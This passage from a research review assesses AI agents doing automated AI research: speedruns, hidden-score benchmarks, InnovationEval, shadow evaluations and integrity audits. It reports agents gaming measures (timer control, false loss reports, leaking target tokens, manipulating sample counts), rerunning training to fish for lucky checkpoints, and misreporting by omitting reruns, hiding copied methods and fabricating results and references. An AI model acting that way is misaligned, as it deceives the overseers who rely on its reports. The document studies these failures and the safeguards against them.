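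The horizon is very sensitive to the human price. If people needed only $1,000 to gain 1%, the horizons would be $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5. If they needed $10,000, the horizons would be $14,400 and $9,400. METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, because it left out the research behind ideas that contributors borrowed and the time contributors spent thinking. One contributor put that background time at about 500 hours over the year. Counting this effort would raise the human price, and with it the agents' horizons. Each model had only one run, so the difference between the top two may be luck.

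One contributor said in an interview, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Both contributors interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For one record, a contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and one worked. METR expects that cheaper experiments would have let the agents reach the same speedup for less money, but would not have increased the speedup much. The laboratory's capacity, *n* in the formula for confirmed improvements, is so large here that it no longer matters, and progress depends on how many good ideas the agents submit.

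This makes the speedrun a poor test of the bottleneck claim, which concerns research where confirming an improvement takes a lot of time or compute. It does show that quick, low-compute confirmation isn't enough to make progress fast. The result applies to agents working alone. METR did not test people working with agents, who might do better than either alone.

### Agents with more room to improve

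Record 78 already included two years of work, some of it by agents. Agents can report much larger gains if they start from a weaker recipe. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which a language model proposes ideas and writes the code, and other software runs the experiments in parallel. After each round, the system prompts the model either to combine ideas that beat the baseline or to propose something different.

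On a version of the speedrun, agents cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 over ten rounds of 80 ideas, a speedup of 1.8 times. The human record was 2.1 minutes by then, so the result mostly showed that the starting recipe was slow.

Their second task was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in mathematics. The best version raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% the best student reached on the same exercise in a Stanford course. That 0.6-point lead is about the size of the sampling error on a benchmark of 5,000 questions. The score was also the highest the model reached at any point in training, and the system kept the best of hundreds of ideas, so selection probably inflated the score, but selection could not explain a 21-point gain over the baseline.

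Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that result in the second round by removing parts of the algorithm and tuning its settings, then stopped improving. GPT-5 also levelled off early. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better versions. When Si and colleagues used the experimental scores as rewards to train a model to propose ideas, the average quality of its ideas improved, but its best ideas did not get better, because it settled on a few that were easy to implement.

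Agents have improved quickly at the speedrun, though from a low starting point. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025, from Meta and the University of Edinburgh) found that leading models struggled to re-implement known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints. Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench* gave later coding agents about 2.7 days and one machine with eight GPUs to match five months of human progress. The agents recovered 9.3% of that progress and spent most of their compute on tuning settings.

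Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, has run the largest public tests. They use the speedrun's optimizer track, where contestants try to reach the same loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps. The model and data stay fixed, and contestants change only the optimizer, the initial parameters and the training settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

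These agents could read what human contestants were publishing, and their best recipes relied heavily on it. Prime Intellect also ran a version in which every idea had to pass a novelty check. The agents then produced many ideas but never beat the baseline.

In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs with 18 models, each on a machine with eight H200 GPUs and without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600.

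| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the human lead closed | Days used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in May but only to 3,234 in August. Part of the difference must come from the longer search in May and Prime Intellect's staff, who stepped in about 100 times. But the May agents could also copy optimizers that people had just published, which fits the contributors' remark to METR that ideas were the limiting factor.

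Fable 5's result, which needed 17% fewer steps than the baseline, is the strongest evidence that newer models can go much further on their own. The search used about 1,700 GPU-hours if the machine was busy throughout, the equivalent of six of Hugging Face's screening runs. Prime Intellect was nevertheless surprised that the agents' winning ingredients all resembled published methods, and could not tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the task.

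The ranking is noisy. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. If those results follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 48 steps, and the best of three runs is about 40 steps better than an average one. Prime Intellect usually launched at least three runs per model and continued the best, so its own experiment was subject to the winner's curse. Opus 5's ten-step lead over Kimi K3 is too small to distinguish from noise, and Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 after 24 hours was only 35 steps. Fable 5's final lead of 194 steps is too large to be explained by this kind of luck, though it also had three times as long.

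### How the agents handled noise

Prime Intellect accepted a new record only if eight runs had an average loss below 3.27859, slightly under the target of 3.28. It chose this margin so that a recipe whose true loss was exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand tries. The margin implies a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.0013, or 0.04% of the loss. That is less than a tenth of the 0.5% in the earlier examples, which is why eight runs are enough to confirm fairly small gains. The agents could not choose the eight seeds, but the seeds never changed, so an agent that submitted many versions could still end up selecting recipes that did well on those particular seeds.

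The noise estimate in the agents' instructions was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of using that estimate, and these runs were concentrated among those with the best results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed gave a slightly different loss. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing recipes on the same seed made small differences easier to detect. Several agents redesigned their screening runs around such comparisons.

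Weaker models often rejected an idea after one seed, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful method because of its own bugs. Stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. They also returned to ideas that had failed earlier, because a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that had each made the result worse alone, and one late test of this kind saved 31 steps.

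The stronger models also removed parts that had stopped helping. In the May experiment, agents had kept adding components and rarely taken any out. Prime Intellect had them remove the components one at a time, which took about 5% of all runs. This improved the best recipe by about 20 steps because some parts had been making it worse. In August, Kimi K3 removed parts without being told to, deleting two methods behind its previous record after a new method made them useless.

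An agent therefore needs judgment even when the measure is fast and precise, to decide how many seeds an idea deserves and how to interpret a failure. Prime Intellect concluded that this judgment separated good runs from bad ones more than the ideas did, since almost every model found the same winning ideas. Newer models seem to be learning the statistical part of checking. But the agents in this experiment had a known target and a low noise level that they could measure in hours, which is much easier than the conditions in research on large models.

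### Protecting the measure

Agents also look for ways to raise a score without improving the model. In early versions of METR's task, agents tried to control the timer, report a false time or loss, and start with a model they had already trained. To prevent this, METR moved the clock and the loss calculation into a program the agents could not edit, and checked that the model was untrained when the clock started.

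In Si and colleagues' experiments, several agents changed the attention mechanism in a way that let the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict, which greatly lowers the loss. The team then wrote its own evaluation, in which the model predicts one token at a time and never sees the answer beforehand. In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, models had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test, so the company fixed the number at eight. It also had another AI system audit the August runs every hour, and stopped the audits after hundreds of reports showed no cheating.

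A model may also remember known improvements rather than discover them. METR first started some agents from record 12, set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named methods from later records. GPT-5.5 never mentioned later records, but several of its changes closely resembled methods used in them. METR discarded these runs and moved the starting point to record 78, after checking that none of the models could describe any later record.

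People did most of this protective work, often only after an agent had found a loophole. But they need to do it roughly once per task, and an agent may then run thousands of experiments. Fast measures therefore greatly reduce the human effort per idea, provided that the task stays the same long enough to justify the effort of designing it. A laboratory that wants agents to work on many different problems has to design and protect a measure for each.

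### Visible and hidden scores

In the speedrun, an agent sees the same score that the judges use. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, which appeared in September 2026, uses separate scores for feedback and judging. It gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 machine learning tasks, such as making a language model run faster on ordinary processors or classifying birds when the background is misleading. After each submission, the agent learns its score on a validation set. Bespoke Labs also scores the best submission so far on a test the agent never sees.

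Because tasks use different units, Bespoke Labs converts each score into a reward. A trivial baseline typically gets 0 and a strong reference solution 0.5. The main measure is the average hidden reward over the day, weighted by time:

(*r*₁Δ*t*₁ + *r*₂Δ*t*₂ + … )/*T*

Here *r*ᵢ is the hidden reward of the best submission during interval *i*, Δ*t*ᵢ is the length of the interval and *T* is 24 hours. An agent that finds a good solution early therefore scores higher than one that finds it late. Bespoke Labs computes the same average for the visible scores, *V*, and measures its gap from the hidden average, *H*, as (*V* − *H*)/max(|*V*|, |*H*|). If *V* were 0.60 and *H* 0.54, the gap would be 10%.

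A gap between visible and hidden scores doesn't prove that an agent has overfitted, since the hidden test may be harder. A run by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the language model task gives stronger evidence of overfitting. The benchmark tracks the submission with the best visible score so far, and at one point the hidden score fell because a new submission replaced one that did better on the hidden test. On average, though, hidden scores kept rising throughout the 24 hours, so the agents' progress was not just a better fit to the validation set.

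Across models, the number of submissions had a weak negative correlation with the hidden score (−0.26), so there was no sign that trying more things helps. A language model classified 200 sampled rounds per system and labeled 55.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's as only tuning the settings of an existing method, compared with 27.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's figure is lower partly because its models did some tuning privately before submitting. GPT-6 Astra led for about the first three hours, then Fable 5.1 overtook it and narrowly led on the time-weighted score by hour 22.

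Bespoke Labs also tested how much of the gain from a day-long run a one-sentence hint could provide. It condensed the lessons from earlier runs into the hint and gave it to a model for a single, much shorter session on 22 of the tasks. Opus 5 scored 0.441 without the hint, 0.547 with it and 0.592 after the full day, so the hint provided about 70% of the longer run's benefit. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 0.403, 0.447 and 0.449, so the hint provided nearly all of it. Much of what the agents gained from hours of experiments was knowledge of which approach works, which can be reused with almost no further experiments, at least on the same task.

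### Testing the program or the idea

A hidden test doesn't show whether a program's score is due to the idea behind it. Ning and colleagues address this question in their audit of the "implementation lottery". They had agents carry out 3,048 programming assignments on 31 tasks, each of which involved classifying rows in tables of data. Each assignment gave the agent a fixed description of an idea, such as stopping training early or filtering out uninformative columns, and left the details open. In one set-up, agents could make only four calls to the language model and two repairs. In the other, they worked more freely in a coding session.

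The main experiment covered 18 of the tasks, with four ideas per task. Agents wrote five programs for each idea. The researchers chose the idea with the best average on one part of the data and kept its highest-scoring program. They then compared that program with twelve new programs for the same idea on a separate part of the data. The selected programs gained more than the new ones.

An agent's own report would overstate the idea even more, because it would give the score that led the agent to choose the program. Measured from that score, the total shortfall was 0.61 points in the restricted set-up and 1.12 in the free one. On 33% of tasks in the restricted set-up and 22% in the free one, the procedure chose an idea worse than the baseline, even after averaging five programs per idea. Letting it keep the baseline halved these errors, but it then rejected a useful idea on 28% and 17% of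 tasks, respectively.

The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. Ning and colleagues planned four main tests of whether judging an idea by several programs leads to better choices than judging it by one, or by the best of several, and none found a clear effect (adjusted *p* of at least 0.56). The gap between selected and new programs was a secondary comparison, also specified in advance. It averaged 0.38 points in the restricted set-up and 0.45 in the free one, but the median task had a gap of only about 0.03 and 0.02, respectively. Among programs that faithfully followed their idea, one task accounted for 97% of the total gap in the free set-up. Without that task, the average fell from 0.33 to 0.01.

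The practical question for an automated laboratory is whether to spend its next run on a new seed or a new program. Suppose it writes *J* programs for an idea and trains each with *K* seeds. If programs differ with standard deviation σ_P and seeds with standard deviation σ_S, the average score has variance

σ_P²/*J* + σ_S²/(*JK*)

Extra seeds shrink only the second term, while extra programs shrink both. But a program also takes effort to write. If writing one costs *w* and training it once costs *t*, the whole test costs *J*(*w* + *Kt*). For a fixed budget, two seeds per program are better than one only if

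*w*/*t* > 2σ_P²/σ_S²

In the audit, this threshold was 13.0 in the restricted setup and 9.5 in the free one. Writing and reviewing a program took only 2.6 and 3.7 times as long as training it, respectively, so one seed per program was the better choice.

For language models, training usually costs far more than writing the code, which strengthens the case for writing new programs over running more seeds. Suppose an agent spends $50 writing a program and trains it in a screening run of 290 GPU-hours, which costs $580 at $2 an hour. A second seed would then be better value than another program only if the variance between seeds were more than 23 times the variance between programs. The laboratory would still have to check that each new program implements the idea, and the cost of checking is included in *w*. The laboratory can also learn less from failures, since a poor average could mean that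 the idea is bad or that the agent often implements it badly.

### Carrying gains to larger models

The most direct way to test whether improvements found with fast measures last is to try them on a larger model. Karpathy (2026), an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, published a simple program called autoresearch that lets an agent search for improvements overnight using a fast measure. The agent edits the code for training a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats.

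Karpathy ran an agent for about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, his small chat model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which relays his account, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Their gains added up, and together these changes also worked on a 24-layer version, cutting the time to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Since Karpathy had already tuned the model by hand, the baseline was probably not weak.

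The agent kept only 20 of its 700 changes. If most of the changes had done nothing and the agent had kept every one that scored higher by luck, it would have kept hundreds, so either most changes did harm or the agent applied a stricter rule than the basic program does. The larger run confirmed that the 20 changes help as a package, and it is a useful test because the agent had not used that model in its search. It does not show that each change helps, and doubling the number of layers is only a small step toward a frontier-scale run.

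Other automated systems have since done better on such tasks. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the company's system achieved the best results on three: training a language model within a fixed budget, training a small model quickly and speeding up GPU code. None of these results required a large model, so they are further evidence that agents can search well but provide little evidence about scale.

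Prime Intellect doubts that methods from its optimizer track would necessarily scale or be useful in real training. The track also counts steps and ignores how long each one takes, so an optimizer can win by doing much more calculation per step. A 17% reduction in steps may therefore save a smaller share of compute, or none. The main speedrun avoids this by measuring time. But its rules favor whatever is fastest for one small model on eight GPUs, including the data loader and the exact length of the schedule, and a laboratory would have to redo that tuning for its own model. Still, Muon came from the speedrun and has succeeded at very large scale.

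METR distinguishes between kinds of research by how much it costs to verify them. A company may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows the true effect of a new pretraining method on a frontier model. But it can often measure quickly whether a change makes a finished model run faster, and METR expects the same to be true of some methods for post-training a model or getting better answers out of it. An agent that speeds up GPU code can check that the output is still correct and time the new code on the hardware the company will actually use, so it doesn't have to predict the result of a larger run.

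## Experiments with automated researchers on open-ended problems

A program can score every attempt an agent makes to speed up code or lower a loss. Most research questions have no such score. The agent has to find a method, decide what evidence would show that it works and write up the results, and then a person has to judge whether to believe them. Several groups tested agents on problems of this kind in 2026.

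An agent can fail at such a problem in two ways, and they cost a laboratory different things. If the agent finds no improvement and admits it, the laboratory has lost some compute. If it finds none but reports one, somebody also has to discover that the report is wrong. Suppose an agent finds and reports a real improvement in a share *q* of its projects, and reports a false one in a share *m* of the others. If the laboratory tests every reported improvement, its hit rate is

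*h* = *q*/(*q* + *m*(1 − *q*))

With *q* at 10% and *m* at 50%, the hit rate is 18%, so the laboratory needs 5.5 confirmations for each real improvement. Doubling *q* to 20% would reduce this to 3, while cutting *m* to 10% instead would reduce it to 1.9. The calculation is the same whether the agent misled the laboratory deliberately or by mistake.

### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. The agent must invent a training method as good as one that human researchers recently published and the model has never seen. Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method from January 2026, as the method to match.

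In reinforcement learning algorithms such as GRPO, a model attempts a problem and gets one reward for the whole attempt, which doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. Often more information is available, such as the error message from a program that crashed. In SDPO, the model reads this feedback and goes back over its own attempt, giving each token a new probability. A token that caused the error should now get a lower probability, because the model knows what went wrong. Training then moves

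P(token | problem) towards P(token | problem, feedback)

for every token in the attempt. The model is its own teacher, and it can learn something from each token, even when the attempt failed.

Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and told them to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong existing baseline. The agents had no internet access. They had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

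Sol's method improved on the baseline, but Fable 5's did not. By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that followed the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Both agents nevertheless reported scores that overstated how good their methods were. When they struggled to make progress, they re-ran nearly identical training and benefited from random variation, since every extra run and every saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) is another chance of a lucky score. In METR's speedrun test, two weaker agents seem to have mistaken lucky scores for real improvements. But the transcripts from InnovationEval show that Fable 5 and Sol knew the reruns would inflate their scores.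 Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

A reader of the write-ups would not have learned this. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some measures, and Sol did not mention them. Both described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that their own reasoning showed they had used. Owen and Bye note that the problem was what the write-ups left out, not any directly untrue statement. They could not tell whether the agents were cheating intentionally, confused or incoherent.

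The omissions made the results harder to check. An agent could retrain the chosen version with new seeds, which would remove the part of the score due to luck. Retraining would not show that the advertised mechanism does nothing, or that the part that works is an old method. To find that out, someone has to remove parts of the method one at a time, know the literature and read the agent's transcripts. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

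Sol has also misbehaved in tests by others. METR evaluated it on software tasks in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

InnovationEval gives weaker evidence about how well agents discover new methods than about how accurately they report results. It compares agents with a single paper, which Epoch AI picked because its method worked. Most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would not have invented SDPO either, so reaching 15% of its gain does not mean that agents are 15% as good as people at research. The evidence of misleading write-ups doesn't depend on this comparison.

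Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, using a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments and then presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the original result.

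Fable 5.1 abandoned a real improvement, an error that checking only reported successes would miss. SDPO was already known to work, so the negative experiments probably reflected a mistake in the code or the settings. The runs also suggest that knowing a good idea isn't enough. The speedrun contributor who told METR that ideas were the bottleneck worked with small changes that are quick to test, whereas a new post-training method is harder to get working.

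### The shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the "shadow evaluation". An agent works on the research question of a paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

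Ordinary peer review is a weaker test. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in, which is another form of the winner's curse.

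Kirgis and colleagues ran two shadow evaluations with Claude Opus 4.8, both based on papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. In the first, agents had to work out how to control a language model's personality. In the second, they had to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and web access. It could also get criticism from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside reviewing tools.

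The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing GPU machines and wrote literature reviews that impressed the graders. The graders also noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But they gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the detector paper 1 ("strong reject"). Before the runs, twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated the chance of a weak accept or better, with a median of 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

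Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs. The first was poor judgment about what a publishable result requires. The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. They also responded to criticism without much creativity, usually by adding caveats or narrowing a claim rather than redesigning the experiment.

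The agents rarely abandoned a failing approach and started again. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and, with 110 hours left, settled on arguing that no such detector could exist. The agents also managed their resources badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five, and used only about a third of its model budget. Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

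However, Kirgis and colleagues read the raw logs and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The personality agent compared its method with a rival method that had the same training budget, and the comparison overturned its main claim. Helper agents made up or misstated results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check them, caught all five.

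In the formula's terms, these runs had low *q* and *m*. They took up the graders' time but would not have led to a confirmation run of a false gain. An honest paper can still mislead if it draws too strong a negative conclusion. The detector paper claimed that no signal could work after a few had failed, and a laboratory that believed this would have stopped looking for one. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that inference "a huge leap".

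Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector test with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. Sol also failed to answer the question, but it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding, whereas it had left its reruns out of its InnovationEval write-up. The difference may come from the task, because InnovationEval required the agent to beat a baseline, so reporting no improvement meant failing, while a research question can have a negative answer. One run of each kind is too few to tell. If the task does explain the difference, agents are most likely to mislead on the tasks AI companies care about most, since improving a model means beating a baseline.

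### The agents' reviews of their own work

The AI reviewer that read the finished papers made many of the same criticisms as the human graders. The table pairs the main criticisms from Kirgis and colleagues' comparison.

| Paper | Human grader's criticism | The agent's final review of its own paper |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | The main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
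| Personality | The measure is weak and may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic, not how wordy the answer is |
| Personality | The training data is small, with little justification | Finding no harmful behaviour after training on a harmless tone is close to true by definition |
| Personality | The writing is dense and heavily hedged | A 40-line block of hedging argues with imaginary reviewers |
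| Detector | A few failed experiments do not show that nothing works | Six hand-designed statistics cannot establish that there is no advantage |
| Detector | The paper adds little to earlier work | The result largely confirms what people already believed |

The self-reviews' verdicts were too lenient, usually a "weak reject" for papers that the experts firmly rejected. The self-reviews listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though every other reviewer was more critical.

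The internal reviewer never recommended acceptance over many rounds of revision. This could mean that it can recognise poor research or that it rejects everything, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that two bad papers aren't enough to tell which. The comparison does show that the agents failed even though they had a fairly accurate list of what was wrong.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Bias is unlikely to explain the verdicts, since the agents' own reviewers also rejected the papers, but it could have influenced how the team explained the failures. Some co-authors see faulty reasoning or fixation on an early idea where the core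 team sees a lack of creativity. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, mentions an outside view that tighter software around the model would fix some of the problems.

The main limitation is that Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, because in-depth grading takes experts several days per paper. A laboratory that judged its agents' open-ended work this carefully would need as much expert time for every project.

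### How often agents' papers match their evidence

Larger collections of AI-written papers show how much honesty varies between agents. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, researchers at Cornell had three agents write 117 papers, 39 each, on 13 computer science topics. Two of the researchers then compared every paper with its code and logs.

| Agent | Paper contradicts its code or results | Invented or false references | Experiments too small for the claim | Experiments differ from the plan |
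|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

Codex rarely misreported anything, but it often ran experiments too small to establish much, and it described many of its papers as pilot studies. Claude Code ran more thorough experiments but sometimes made up results when an experiment failed. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, spent the least time running them and sometimes reported baselines it had never run. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Codex's papers were still accurate enough for a laboratory to decide which ideas deserved a larger test, but it would have to check Kimi Code's papers line by line to know what had happened.

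These models are now several generations old. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested newer ones on problems in physics, chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning. Ten scientists, most with links to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each wrote one paper for every proposal. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Although the agents had been given the integrity rules in advance, 114 papers failed the integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the logs.

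Six of the nine agents wrote no papers that passed the integrity check. Of the other three, GPT-6 Astra had 11 that passed, GPT-5.6 Sol had six and Claude Opus 5.5 had four. Fable 5, which did best in Prime Intellect's August speedruns, had none, so an agent's skill at finding improvements is a poor guide to whether its reports are accurate. The check was strict, because one failed item failed the whole paper. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and may have favoured its own papers or those of another OpenAI model.

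This method is much quicker per paper than expert grading. The agents took about 14 hours on average to produce a paper, and the automated judge took about 28 minutes to assess it. Most of the human effort came beforehand, when the scientists specified the conditions and made 112 edits to the draft tasks and grading rules. A laboratory would have to repeat this work for every new question, as with the speedrun's protected measure.

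Checking many reports takes time even if they are accurate. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a field or topic, access to papers and computing tools, and no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. A proof assistant verified some of the results, but proof assistants can seldom verify a claim that one training method beats another.

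### Whether the agents' methods generalize

A method that works on one dataset at one size may fail elsewhere, as the re-tests of published improvements showed. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could invent methods that work across datasets and sizes. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may change only one component, such as an optimizer or a training objective. The rest of the code stays fixed, so the agent cannot raise its score by enlarging the model or training it for longer. Tasks with noisy scores use several seeds.

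Each task measures the method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and compares it with at least three strong human methods. On each measure, the worst human method gets 0 and the best gets 0.5. The task score is the geometric mean of the settings:

*S* = (*S*₁ × *S*₂ × … × *S*_K)^(1/*K*)

If a method scores 0.7 in two settings and 0.1 in a third, its ordinary average is 0.5, level with the best human method, but its geometric mean is 0.37. An agent therefore can't make up for a failure in one setting by doing very well in another.

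Lyu and colleagues found that agents built on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were far from reliably surpassing the human methods. The agents were better at tuning methods than inventing them, and human experts who read their work found few truly new mechanisms, which were often weakly justified. Lyu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the agents' scientific judgment, including how they formed hypotheses, used their limited trials and interpreted the results.

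MLS-Bench provides less evidence about scale than about variety. Running every task takes about 705 H100-hours, or five hours per task on average, so most experiments are small. When Lyu and colleagues shrank a task, they required the smaller version to rank the known human methods in the same order as the published results. This makes the small version a fair test of those methods, but a new method can still depend on scale differently. The slow-starting candidate in the earlier scaling example would lose such a test even though it wins in large runs.

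The benchmark says little about honesty, because fixed code measures the method and the agent doesn't need to persuade anyone.

### Whether more compute would have helped

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* concluded that compute was not the bottleneck, because the average score of Codex's papers fell by 0.25 points when it had faster GPUs. The comparison had 24 papers on each side, three for each of eight topics. If these scores vary about as much as Codex's scores from another automated reviewer, which had a standard deviation of 0.85, the difference has a standard error of about 0.25. The result is therefore consistent with no effect or a gain of up to about 0.2 points, but probably not with a large gain.

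Codex was also the agent least likely to benefit. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with 11 for Claude Code and 13 for Kimi Code, and tended to limit itself to pilot studies. The researchers did not repeat the test with the other two agents.

The shadow evaluations support the same conclusion, with one exception. Both Opus 4.8 agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and the graders objected to their choice of experiments, not the number. Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had little left when it began to scale up a candidate. A larger budget might have helped, but a better plan would have helped without any extra money.

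Compute could still limit better agents. These agents failed before they had an idea worth testing in a large run, so the compute needed for such a run never mattered. The experiments were also small by design, and the human research for the two NeurIPS papers used far more GPU time than the agents did.

### Epoch AI's own work, and newer models

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's own tasks, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues stress that a task at 65% is still a failure, because a person has to find and fix the mistakes.

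In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, although its own set-up had caused them. There is no sign that Astra meant to mislead, but a reader who trusted the report would have believed something false. To catch the error, someone had to ask why so many answers were missing.

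Across the October tasks, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding or data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. In November, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested those two models and four others on its staff's work. Epoch AI graded its own tasks by its own standards, so the results may not carry over to a laboratory that trains models. But the tasks are real, and the graders know what they would accept from a colleague.

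Epoch AI has already dropped one task from the test, and now partly automates it, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt. Other scores may become outdated just as quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date, whereas a measured ability does not become outdated in the same way. Their point applies to most of the cases described here in which a model failed to find a method, since Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 all have successors. Even so, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target on a November benchmark of 25 machine learning research challenges, in which agents had 12 hours and had to design their own experiments and measures.

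Public tests can also understate the AI research abilities available to companies. Kirgis and colleagues did not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in InnovationEval, Anthropic's own staff may get better research from the model than Epoch AI did.

Failures of honesty may not decline as predictably. GPT-6 Astra had by far the best integrity record in the tests by Lee and colleagues, yet in InnovationEval it did not mention the method it had copied. To learn whether its successors do better, researchers need problems whose answers those models have not read. Epoch AI can no longer use SDPO for this purpose, and each new shadow evaluation needs another unpublished paper whose authors are willing to spend days grading an agent's attempt at their question.

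## Whether AI systems can do the checking

Experts needed days to grade each agent's paper in the shadow evaluations, and checking takes time elsewhere in science too. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. If AI systems could do the checking reliably, a laboratory could run more agents without hiring more experts.

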